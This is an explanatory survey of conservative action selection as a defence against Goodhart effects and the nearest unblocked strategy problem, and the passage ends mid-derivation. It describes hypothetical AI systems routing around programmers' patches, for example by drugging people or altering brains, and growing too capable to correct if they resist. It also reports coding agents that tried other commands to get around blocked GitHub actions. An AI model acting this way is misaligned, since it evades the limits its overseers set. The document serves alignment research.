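# Conservative action selection as a defence against Goodhart effects and the nearest unblocked strategy problem

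## Goodhart effects, patched goals and the nearest unblocked strategy

Conservative action selection is a family of proposals for keeping an artificial agent from doing harm when its designers cannot state exactly what they want. Such an agent prefers actions that are familiar, or that look good on every plausible reading of its instructions, to the actions that score highest on the goal as written. The proposals address two related problems, Goodhart effects and the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Goodhart effects are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The nearest unblocked strategy problem occurs when designers forbid one bad behaviour and the system moves to the most similar behaviour they have not forbidden.

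Goodhart effects and the nearest unblocked strategy problem both begin with a gap between the true utility, U, and the proxy reward, V. U is what the designers actually want, which nobody can write down completely. V is the stated or learned score that the agent optimises instead. Companies use proxies too. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, according to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Such a scheme makes the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity than it was before. In a firm, though, the obstacle is usually measurement. Manager and employee both know roughly what a successful company looks like, and V serves as a check on the employee. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) points out that for an AI system U is hard to define, and that V is the system's own goal, with no better-informed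 motive behind it.

How much the gap matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the agent pushes towards high V. A simple model keeps only the states of the world where V is at least c, and increases the pressure by raising c. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a smoother version, in which the agent chooses a probability distribution over policies to maximise λ times the expected V, minus the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between its choice and a harmless starting distribution. When λ is near zero, the agent stays close to the starting distribution, and as λ grows, it gives more weight to V.

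### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four kinds. Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all four with basketball, where height is the proxy and skill is the goal.

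Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If V equals U plus a random error, then choosing the option with the highest V selects for both a high U and a large error, so U will predictably be lower than V. For example, height helps at basketball, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. Every inexact proxy has this effect, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates it the most benign of the four Goodhart effects because the option with the highest V is still the best bet.

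That reassurance holds when the errors are about equally large for every option. In a counterexample from Arbital, five actions are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, yet the highest one belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten. Searching for high V therefore tends to select the actions the agent knows least about, and a wider search can turn up larger errors.

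Extremal Goodhart arises because worlds where V is extreme may differ in kind from those where people observed the correlation between V and U. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a mathematical version. Suppose U and V are positively correlated normal variables with mean zero, and only points within a distance n of the origin are possible. Draw k points and keep the one with the highest V. As k increases, both V and U improve at first. But V cannot exceed n, and where V equals n, U is zero. With enough draws, the shape of the boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation, and U ends up no better than for an average draw.

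Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. For example, if height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy, a person who wants to be taller might notice that good players are tall and take up basketball. The effect vanishes if one selects cases that already have a high proxy value instead of producing them. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims, who learns which proxy is in use and games it, as when height is the proxy for skill and aspiring professional players lie about their height.

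*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional error hardly seems to be what the original law was about. *The reverse Goodhart problem* draws a distinction that matters more for judging whether caution helps, between two claims that people often conflate. The first, that maximising V raises U by less than maximising U would, is true by definition. The second and stronger claim, that U eventually starts to fall under strong optimisation of V, does not hold for every pair of U and V. With equal, well-behaved noise, the agent loses something by using a proxy but should still push V as high as it can, because restraint would only reduce U. The case for conservative agents needs the stronger claim, which holds in the bounded example.

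### The happiness maximiser and its patches

When a proxy fails, designers can add a patch to V, which is a penalty or prohibition meant to exclude one bad behaviour they have observed or foreseen. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* uses a hypothetical story to explain why this may not work.

In one thought experiment, an AI system has the goal of human happiness, defined as a function over the states of human brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and add computing power. This widens its range of possible plans, and a plan to give people heroin now scores highest. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans.

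| What the programmers penalise | What scores highest after the next gain in capability |
|---|---|
| The AI administers heroin | The AI administers cocaine |
| The AI administers any drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs | The AI researches a new happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly administers any psychoactive drug | The AI builds a separate machine to administer heroin |
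| Any machine forcibly administers heroin | The AI pays humans to administer it |
| Anyone gives people happiness-producing drugs against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals | The AI runs an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuade humans to use drugs | The AI alters human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates |

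After the last patch, the system goes back to the landladies and their garbage, and the problem seems to be fixed. By the time it can carry out the brain-altering plan, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit if it resists. The failure does not depend on malice, and the story makes favourable assumptions up to that point: the programmers can read the system's plans, and it neither deceives them nor resists their corrections.

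In general, let Vᵢ be the proxy on round i (the article's symbol is Uᵢ) and Xᵢ the attainable option that maximises it. The designers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ to get a new proxy, Vᵢ₊₁ = Vᵢ + Pᵢ. The agent settles on a new optimum, Xᵢ*, that looks acceptable. Then more options become available to the agent, and the optimum moves to Xᵢ₊₁, which is as similar to Xᵢ as Pᵢ allows.

Suppose, for illustration, that heroin scores 90 on V, cocaine 88 and jokes 5, and that the penalty lowers heroin's score to −10. While the agent has no way to get cocaine, jokes score highest and the patch appears to have worked. Once the agent can get cocaine, cocaine wins by 83 points. The replacement is so similar to heroin because whatever made heroin score well also makes cocaine score well, and the penalty applies only to the category the programmers named. A quiet period after a patch is therefore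 poor evidence that the patch has succeeded.

### When to expect the problem

Arbital lists three preconditions for a prohibition to fail this way. First, the agent must choose actions by their consequences, or run some similar search, so that the criterion that favoured X can also favour a neighbour of X. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because if a program must not play in the centre, one can check that none of the other squares is the centre under another description. Third, the agent must lack a complete specification of what counts as valuable. Chess is too complicated for people to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its designers don't have to keep adding patches. The article's evidence that the mechanism operates in practice comes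 from human behaviour. When a law bans a profitable scheme, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to a very similar scheme.

Arbital argues that, because value is complex, even a clever agent may not grasp the instruction "make people happy, but not in a perverse way" after a few examples of perverse ways to make people happy. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that poison a human being has a very intricate shape, and the word can be short only because people already know how to apply it. "Low-value" compresses far more information. The single instruction would be enough for an agent that already had the full concept. Otherwise, a handful of patches or labelled examples will probably leave some dimension of the concept unspecified, and a search through a large enough space of plans can find plans that vary along it.

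Marklund and colleagues turn a version of this argument into a theorem. They grant that designers can typically patch any one failure after identifying it, and locate the trouble in the number of possible failures. Their result is a lower bound on how many bits of information about U the proxy must carry if a fully capable agent that maximises it is to stay above a safety threshold t:

bits ≥ D(t ‖ b) / a

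Here b is roughly the true value (the average plus half a standard deviation) that results when such an agent maximises a goal unrelated to U. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities t and b. The term a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable exact outcome if it tried. A small a makes the bound large because the proxy must then rank a great many outcomes correctly before the agent reaches one that is both safe and achievable.

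The size of the bound depends on the values chosen for its parameters. With t at 0.5, b at 0.01 and a at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or some 300 kilobytes, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total for a coding agent by supposing that describing a single outcome takes terabytes and that the list contains millions or billions of outcomes. By their own formula, though, the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, so the conclusion holds only if they are astronomically rare. The theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The bound stays just as high if the members of a group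 are either all attainable or all unattainable. The theorems do not establish how far a real system can generalise from one patch to dissimilar cases.

A system can also learn its prohibitions in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, credits the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and applies it to learned goals. In their example, a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, a wide search for ways to make money will probably find some that meet the system's own standard of honesty but that people would call dishonest. A milder pattern of the same type already occurs in tests of coding agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that were blocked from certain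 GitHub actions and tried other commands to get around the block.

### Whitelists and blacklists

Arbital concludes that designers should stop working by subtraction. A blacklist permits every conceivable plan except those in the forbidden categories, so each gain in capability adds plans that nobody has examined, and they are allowed by default. A whitelist permits only approved strategies and things very like them, and a new plan is out unless it resembles something on the list. (The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under the article, agreed that maximising a goal minus ad hoc penalties looked doomed, and doubted that anyone would build such a system.)

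Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a number puzzle to work toward a definition of "very like". In the puzzle, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simple rule "all odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and enormous numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far fewer. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is simple and also admits as few cases as possible.

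The same article applies the idea to an AI system that must make a burrito safe to eat. Under a blacklist, the system may learn nothing about ricin from a burrito that contains botulinum toxin and is labelled "bad", and it may learn nothing about radioactive iodine from examples of both. Under a whitelist, the designers show it good burritos, none of which contain poison, and it stays close to those examples. The designers then don't have to think of every poison, but they do have to trust the whitelist's boundary. Arbital warns that strong optimisation may find dangerous cases that the definition of "conservative" allows.

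The whitelist targets the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which is narrower than Goodhart effects in general. A Goodhart effect can appear the first time anyone optimises an imperfect V, before any patch, and a proxy that tracks U more closely will reduce some forms of it. The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises when designers repair V piecemeal. Each repair removes a failure they recognised and leaves the rest of V unchanged, so V may match U no better in regions the agent has yet to reach. Arbital raises the concern that developers who need today's system to show no visible problems have an incentive to rely on patches, which can achieve that but provide little evidence about how a more capable successor will behave.

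### Three kinds of caution

Later proposals take three approaches. In the first, the agent treats the stated reward, including any patches, as evidence about what people value, and weighs the many goals consistent with that evidence. In the second, it takes only actions that look good under every plausible reading of the goal. In the third, it stays close to behaviour that people already regard as safe. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the better-scoring actions that a trusted person might take.

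"Conservative" means something different in each case. An agent that weighs many readings of its goal is cautious about interpretation, but may still adopt a strange plan that scores badly under a few readings if it scores well enough under the others. An agent that requires a plan to be acceptable under every reading is cautious about the worst case, but can still adopt a plan that no human has ever tried. An agent that stays near trusted behaviour is cautious about novelty, and its safety depends on what that behaviour includes. In an example from Arbital, a conservative planner tasked with making people smile might confine itself to existing drugs, such as heroin, rather than invent new ones.

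## Treating the stated reward as evidence about what people value

A patch fails when the agent takes it as a complete statement of what people value. Given "Do not crush the baby", such an agent assigns no value to any other fragile object in the room. In an April 2019 post, Armstrong proposes that designers replace the patch "avoid X" with the statement "I am telling you to avoid X". The new wording describes something a person did, so the agent can treat it as evidence. It can then treat X as one example of a wider class, by working out why the person mentioned X, what else that person probably cares about, and how often people forget to mention such things.

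V = W + Δ, where W is the designers' best attempt to write down U and Δ encodes their knowledge that W is oversimplified. Armstrong does not specify the mathematical form of Δ, but the simplest reading is a probability distribution over the ways W might be wrong. He compares the idea to an image classifier. A network that treated each training photo of a dog as a separate patch would define "dog" as anything almost identical to those photos, and "cat" as everything else. Working classifiers treat the photos as samples from a larger, vaguer category, and Armstrong asks whether a system could build up "friendliness" in the same way from people's failed attempts to define it.

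Designers can write their doubts into V because it is the AI system's own goal. An employee, by contrast, would only get more room to misbehave from a more complicated goal. On this view, Goodhart effects occur because designers leave out information they have. By the third patch, for example, the programmers of the happiness maximiser had good evidence that their lists of forbidden drugs were incomplete, but they put only the lists into V.

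### A robot among unfamiliar objects

In Armstrong's example, a robot moves one square at a time on a simulated board called a gridworld. The robot has to reach a flag and loses 1 point for each turn before it gets there. With only this rule, it runs over a baby on the way. When the designers add a 100-point penalty for running over babies, the robot steers around the baby but crushes some vases, which people also valued.

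The robot then meets six types of object whose value it doesn't know. The designers label a few examples by hand, and a learning algorithm generalises from them to estimate that people value about one object in six and that each valued object is worth a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing a valued object therefore lowers the score by 10. If p is the share of objects that people value, a route of n steps over k unknown objects has an expected score of −n − 10kp. Armstrong's best route takes 9 steps and crushes 2 objects, which gives −9 − 10(2/6), or about −12.33. Two routes invented for comparison show how the choice depends on p.

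| Route | p = 1/6 | p = 1/3 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps, 2 objects (Armstrong's) | **−12.33** | −15.67 | −19.00 |
| 11 steps, 1 object (invented) | −12.67 | **−14.33** | −16.00 |
| 15 steps, no objects (invented) | −15.00 | −15.00 | **−15.00** |

The 9-step route is best while p is below 1/5, the 11-step route between 1/5 and 2/5, and the 15-step route above that. The robot maximises an ordinary average, with no added pessimism, and it becomes careful because the average now includes a penalty that W omitted. The same change addresses the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Under a blacklist, crushing an unlisted type of object carries no penalty, whereas here it carries an expected penalty of 10p from the moment the robot meets the object. The penalty therefore also covers the additional objects that a more capable robot can reach.

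The result depends on p being roughly right, and people are overconfident about their own values. They are better at saying afterwards that the robot shouldn't have crushed the vase than at listing in advance everything it shouldn't crush. Suppose that in hindsight they value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, then raise it to one in nine after too many breakages, and finally to one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate. On the three routes in the table, these revisions wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, because all three estimates are below 1/5.

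The robot can do better by treating the revisions as data. It sees that the first estimate, the correction, and the further correction meant to allow for earlier mistakes all fell short, so it goes straight to an estimate of one in three and takes a route that risks only one object. Armstrong likens this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to correct for it. The usual cure is to look at how long similar projects took. The robot's version needs a history of breakages and complaints, which is acceptable when only vases are at stake, but it would be of little use for a mistake that people could not survive or reverse.

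Armstrong extends the example into a four-step process. The designers give the system W, then encode what they know about how far W may be from U. The system uses their later behaviour to estimate how well they encoded it, and corrects for their errors. The designers and the system then repeat the encoding and correction for other kinds of uncertainty. The gridworld has only one kind, about what share of the objects people value. But people might care only that one object of each type survives, or value certain objects only in pairs, so the system's model has to be rich enough to represent such preferences. The system can leave open which of them people hold, as long as it accounts for that uncertainty and roughly how much depends on it.

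Some of what people don't know about their values is hard to include at all. Armstrong observes that the idea of human value being fragile is fairly recent, and that before anyone had put it into words, nobody would have thought to estimate how complex human values are. He concedes that there may be uncertainty that no model of Δ can contain. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting under the post, asked about a specific case. Suppose a certain kind of computation is extremely bad, but W gives it a value of 0 and Δ includes no doubt about that. How would the system discover the mistake? Armstrong replied that the last part of his proposal was "aspirational" and underdeveloped, and that his main claim was that Goodhart effects can be defeated in certain circumstances. (Wei Dai also objected that an agent which serves a blurred goal forever may waste enormous resources.)

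### Inferring the true reward from the designer's proxy

Two years earlier, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had given a more exact version of the idea. It treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer intended. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward that leads to better behaviour, judged by the intended reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. The paper compares this to how people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, if there was no lava in the training environment, the robot can infer very little from the designer's failure to mention it.

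In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Write w for a candidate set of true weights and w̃ for the weights in the designer's proxy. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the routes that a robot optimising the proxy would take in the training environment. The probability that w is the true set of weights is then

P(w | w̃, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

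P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the robot sees the proxy. β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so the formula gives a candidate w more weight only if the chosen proxy does well under w compared with the alternatives. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every route a high score would seem to explain any proxy.

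Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each alternative proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over routes, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a person's goals from demonstrations of their behaviour. The robot works out how it would act in training if it optimised the proxy, treats that behaviour as β identical demonstrations by a person, and infers that person's goals. A higher β represents more trust in the designer.

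The training environment contains no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero, whichever proxy the robot optimises. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w), and the robot's beliefs about that weight stay as they were in the prior, while the proxy does give it information about the weight on grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training. At test time, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head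 for the lava.

A harder condition replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The imagined designer wanted to assign +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist. The proxy came either from a regression on 1,000 sampled squares or from a classifier trained to recognise the three known terrains.

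In the simple conditions, the robots using inverse reward design mostly stayed off the lava and preferred the target on which both sensors agreed. With the regression proxy they still avoided lava, although they had no indicator for it and the designer had never considered it. Every method had more trouble with the classifier. It has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square on the map for the target. The designer's choice of inputs can therefore hide the uncertainty that the method relies on.

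Uncertainty about the reward would not have kept these robots out of the lava unless they also planned cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward over many candidate reward functions gives the same plan as maximising the reward with the average weights, so uncertainty around the average has no effect on the plan. In an invented example, the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that can save one step by crossing lava will cross it. The experimenters instead drew sample weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score. In the example, the worst-case weight on lava is −10, so the robot goes around.

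Armstrong's robot needs no such rule, because averaging already makes it cautious. It has learned that unlisted objects are sometimes worth protecting, and nothing in the example makes crushing one desirable. In the lava example, however, the robot considers lava as likely to be good as bad. Whether uncertainty makes an agent careful therefore depends on what it knows about the direction of its designers' mistakes. Averaging may be enough if the agent has learned that people mostly forget to mention costs, but an agent that doesn't know which way they err needs some added aversion to risk.

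Risk-averse planning also requires choosing a zero point, because a worst-case score means little without something to compare it to. Adding the same constant to the features of every route leaves the best average plan unchanged, but it can change the best worst-case plan. If the zero point matches the features of one of two actions, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless the other is better under every sampled set of weights. Of the zero points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the typical feature counts from training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like those available in training.

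"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges other limits of its method. A risk-averse robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and the paper proposes follow-up questions to the designer as the likely solution. The prior must also give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of the three colours that comes close to what the designer wanted. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are simple and independent, which would be false of a designer who always forgets the same sort of thing, like people who keep underestimating how many objects they value.

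The conference reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) liked the formulation, but one wanted to see it used on a real-world problem with a reward from a human, and another asked where the prior would come from. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) partly meets the first request. It estimates how uncertain a robot is about the reward for each kind of terrain and has the robot avoid terrain where the uncertainty is high, but the human provides a demonstration rather than a written reward.

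### When backing the likeliest reward is the right choice

An agent that averages over candidate rewards can still pursue only one of them. In the main example of *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. One candidate reward gives 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

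Armstrong argues that this policy is correct, although it looks like a Goodhart effect because a gap of 0.2 percentage points has made an almost equally likely candidate irrelevant. Suppose a person cares only about the right-hand reward and must choose the robot's policy before learning which candidate will be more likely. If the robot pursues only the more likely reward, that person has an even chance of getting 1 point per turn, for an average of 0.5. If the robot keeps walking back and forth, it spends half its time on the middle square, where it earns nothing, and only one turn in four on the right-hand square. Longer stays at each end bring the average closer to 0.5 but never above it. The same reasoning applies to a person who cares only about the left-hand reward, so both would accept the policy in advance, even though one of them would later regret it.

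The argument works because the rewards are linear. The thousandth turn on the left square is worth as much as the first, so staying there never makes the right square relatively more attractive. Armstrong concludes that people who fear such outcomes must know something about their true values that the example leaves out, and he suggests it is that those values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with ordinary amounts of each.

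To see what difference this makes, he changes the rewards so that a turn on a square earns 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns the robot has already spent there, and adds a discount so that later points count for less. With any discount, and any probabilities above zero, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often. While the robot stays on the left, the value of another turn there keeps falling towards zero but the next turn on the right keeps its value, so moving eventually becomes worthwhile.

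How soon the robot prefers the right square depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose it starts on the left, takes natural logarithms, and can ignore discounting and whatever it loses by walking. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the right square becomes more attractive almost at once. With 90% and 10%, this takes about 3,000 turns, and with 99.9% and 0.1%, it takes around 10⁴³³. In practice, returns that diminish this slowly protect a candidate reward that the agent takes seriously, but not one that it considers very unlikely.

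The true reward, U, may well look unlikely to a learning system, because such systems usually favour simple explanations and Armstrong expects U to be more complicated than its rivals. In the worst case, U is missing from the list of candidates. He thinks solving this problem is probably the most important task in the area. Abram Demski has raised a related objection, that reward uncertainty may not hold up under strong optimisation.

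Armstrong adds that the agent should average over the candidate rewards instead of adopting the most likely one. The difference doesn't matter for the left-right robot, because serving one reward always means giving up the other, but in general a compromise may do better than either extreme. The agent also has to put the candidates on a common scale. Otherwise it will focus on rewards that are easy to increase, such as a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives", at the expense of rewards that are hard to satisfy, such as actual flourishing. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize.

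If all of these conditions hold, he says, people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects. If some fail, the damage depends on how compatible the candidate rewards are. Suppose a new square gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. It averages about 0.60 at the original probabilities, more than the 0.501 available on the left square, so the robot chooses this compromise. If another square gives 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, it averages about 0.70, so the robot goes there instead, even though the result is actively harmful under the less likely candidate. The danger is greatest when the candidates are opposed, as with keeping people happy and a form of utilitarianism that aims only to reduce suffering.

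One commenter doubted that a system could infer exactly how quickly returns diminish, and expected the candidate rewards with the slowest-diminishing returns to dominate the average. Armstrong answered that the agent should rescale those too, though he admits in the post that every standard method of rescaling introduces some distortion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that the analysis assumes the agent can learn nothing more about the true reward. An agent that can gather information will almost always do worse if it settles on the most likely or the average reward too early.

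### Extending a concept to new situations

The conditions in *When Goodharting is optimal* do not specify where the candidate rewards come from. Armstrong's later work starts from the observation that most human concepts are bundles of features that usually go together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain followed. A police AI trained on that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this "model splintering", which happens when the world changes so much that a once-valid concept no longer applies. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

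Training data can cause the same problem. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves only on snow and foxes only on grass may learn to tell white from green. In a real case, medical researchers found that a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays was actually detecting the chest drains used to treat them. The training examples fit two concepts equally well, and the system learned the simpler one.

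An agent that handled this well would first notice when a situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike the ones from which it learned its reward. It would then list the rewards that fit its training and look for behaviour compatible with several of them. Armstrong imagines an agent that has learned to go through a maze to a red door, the only red thing there. It is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training fits both a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things, so it visits both the door and the window. If it can ask a person which one they meant, it gives up some reward to do so. If the reward might instead be for every turn spent beside the object, visiting both is not enough, and the agent has to stay beside the more likely object or, if returns diminish, alternate between the two.

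More powerful agents can create unfamiliar situations themselves. For these agents, Armstrong suggests preserving the usual features of a good outcome. Suppose an agent has watched surgeons remove tumours, and each operation was scored by how few cancer cells remained. Laser surgery and dissolving the patient in acid would both score well. But after successful operations, patients tend to survive, thank their surgeon, pay taxes for some years and have a higher risk of dementia, because they live longer. Acid destroys this pattern while laser surgery mostly preserves it, so an agent that raises the score while preserving the pattern chooses the laser.

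An agent that preserves the whole pattern found in examples of good surgery also preserves the parts nobody wants. It would cause some unnecessary pain, leave the risk of dementia unchanged, and prod patients to thank the surgeon and fill in their tax returns. Armstrong proposes that people tell the agent which features it may ignore or improve, and that it change those only until the rest of the pattern starts to break. The agent could then relieve a patient's pain, but not by keeping the patient permanently drugged, because that no longer fits the pattern of a good recovery. If the agent follows the pattern too strictly, it copies human surgeons, even in their use of a scalpel. In this form the proposal already borrows from the approach of staying near trusted behaviour, since the examples of good surgery determine what counts as normal.

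### Tests in a video game

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests ACE, an algorithm for concept extrapolation, on a platform game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. At test time the coin could be anywhere. Researchers use the game to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

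The standard agent trained on 100,000 levels. The ACE agent learned from the same kind of levels and then explored 50 of the new levels without reward information, moving mostly to the right. From the images it collected, it produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end or that it was for getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two rewards. Another version showed a person a typical image for each hypothesis, and the person chose the one with the coin. This version then practised in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

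| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The random mixture does well, and the game suits hedging, because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right-hand end. Hedging over both hypotheses improved on the standard agent by about 6 percentage points, half the improvement of the version that received a person's answer. Some of the improvement may have come from exposure to the new levels, which the standard agent did not have. ACE is proprietary and its developers ran the test themselves, so outsiders cannot easily check what produced the gain. Armstrong and colleagues describe success in one test environment as "a good start".

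Later work on goal misgeneralisation mostly tries other remedies or studies the failure itself. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same game, and its agent still detects unfamiliar situations, but it then stops and asks an expert for help instead of weighing several rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on several tasks in sequence, then offers them two objects at once and counts how often they choose each, aiming to predict which goal an agent will carry into a new setting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that does not distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

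*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Armstrong's by trying to remove the ambiguity during training. It gives the agent levels in which the intended goal and alternative goals require different behaviour. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in those levels, but the paper acknowledges that designers may get the reward wrong in these unusual cases. It leaves to future work how an agent should behave when the true goal remains uncertain there.

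## Acting only on what looks good under every plausible reading

An agent that cannot tell which of several goals people meant can still avoid plans that would be bad under even one of them if it judges each option by its worst plausible score instead of its average score. Armstrong's robot, which gives one reward a probability of 50.1% and the other 49.9%, would choose a different square under this rule than it would by averaging.

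| Square | Left reward | Right reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.5** |
| High score with a risk of harm | 1.5 | −0.1 | **0.70** | −0.1 |

The averaging robot goes to the last square, while the worst-case robot takes the compromise. The worst-case robot scores about 0.1 points less on average but gets at least 0.5 whichever reward people meant.

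An agent following the worst-case rule would make the same choice if the right-hand reward had a probability of only 1%. This matters because Armstrong expects the true reward to look unlikely to a learning system. The rule gives the true reward full influence as long as it is on the list. It also gives full influence to every foolish reward on the list, so the agent's choice depends heavily on which readings count as plausible.

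### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Pessimism also corrects regressional Goodhart, which arises from noise even when there is only one goal. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and an agent has tried each of them once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten results will average about 1.5 purely through luck.

The error is hard to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as medical histories or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything for itself. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the problem to a link between the agent's choice and its errors. Both depend on the same records, and an action with few records can look excellent by chance. If the choice were independent of the errors, unbiased errors would cancel out on average.

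Their remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin that is larger when there is less evidence. In the invented example below, the noise again has a standard deviation of 1, and the margin for an action with N trials is 2/√N.

| Action | Trials | True value | Average result | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | **0.25** |
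| B | 25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C | 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| D | 1 | 0.00 | **1.40** | 2.00 | −0.60 |

An agent that trusts the averages picks D, which is worth nothing, while one that uses the lower bounds picks A, the best of the four. Using lower bounds also works in Arbital's example of ten actions, where the action with the highest estimate was bad about nine times in ten. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate cuts that to about one time in 18, and subtracting three cuts it to about one in 360.

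The reason takes one line of algebra. Let μ be an action's true value, μ̂ the estimate and Γ the margin. Let â be the action with the highest lower bound, and a* the action that is really best. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, then

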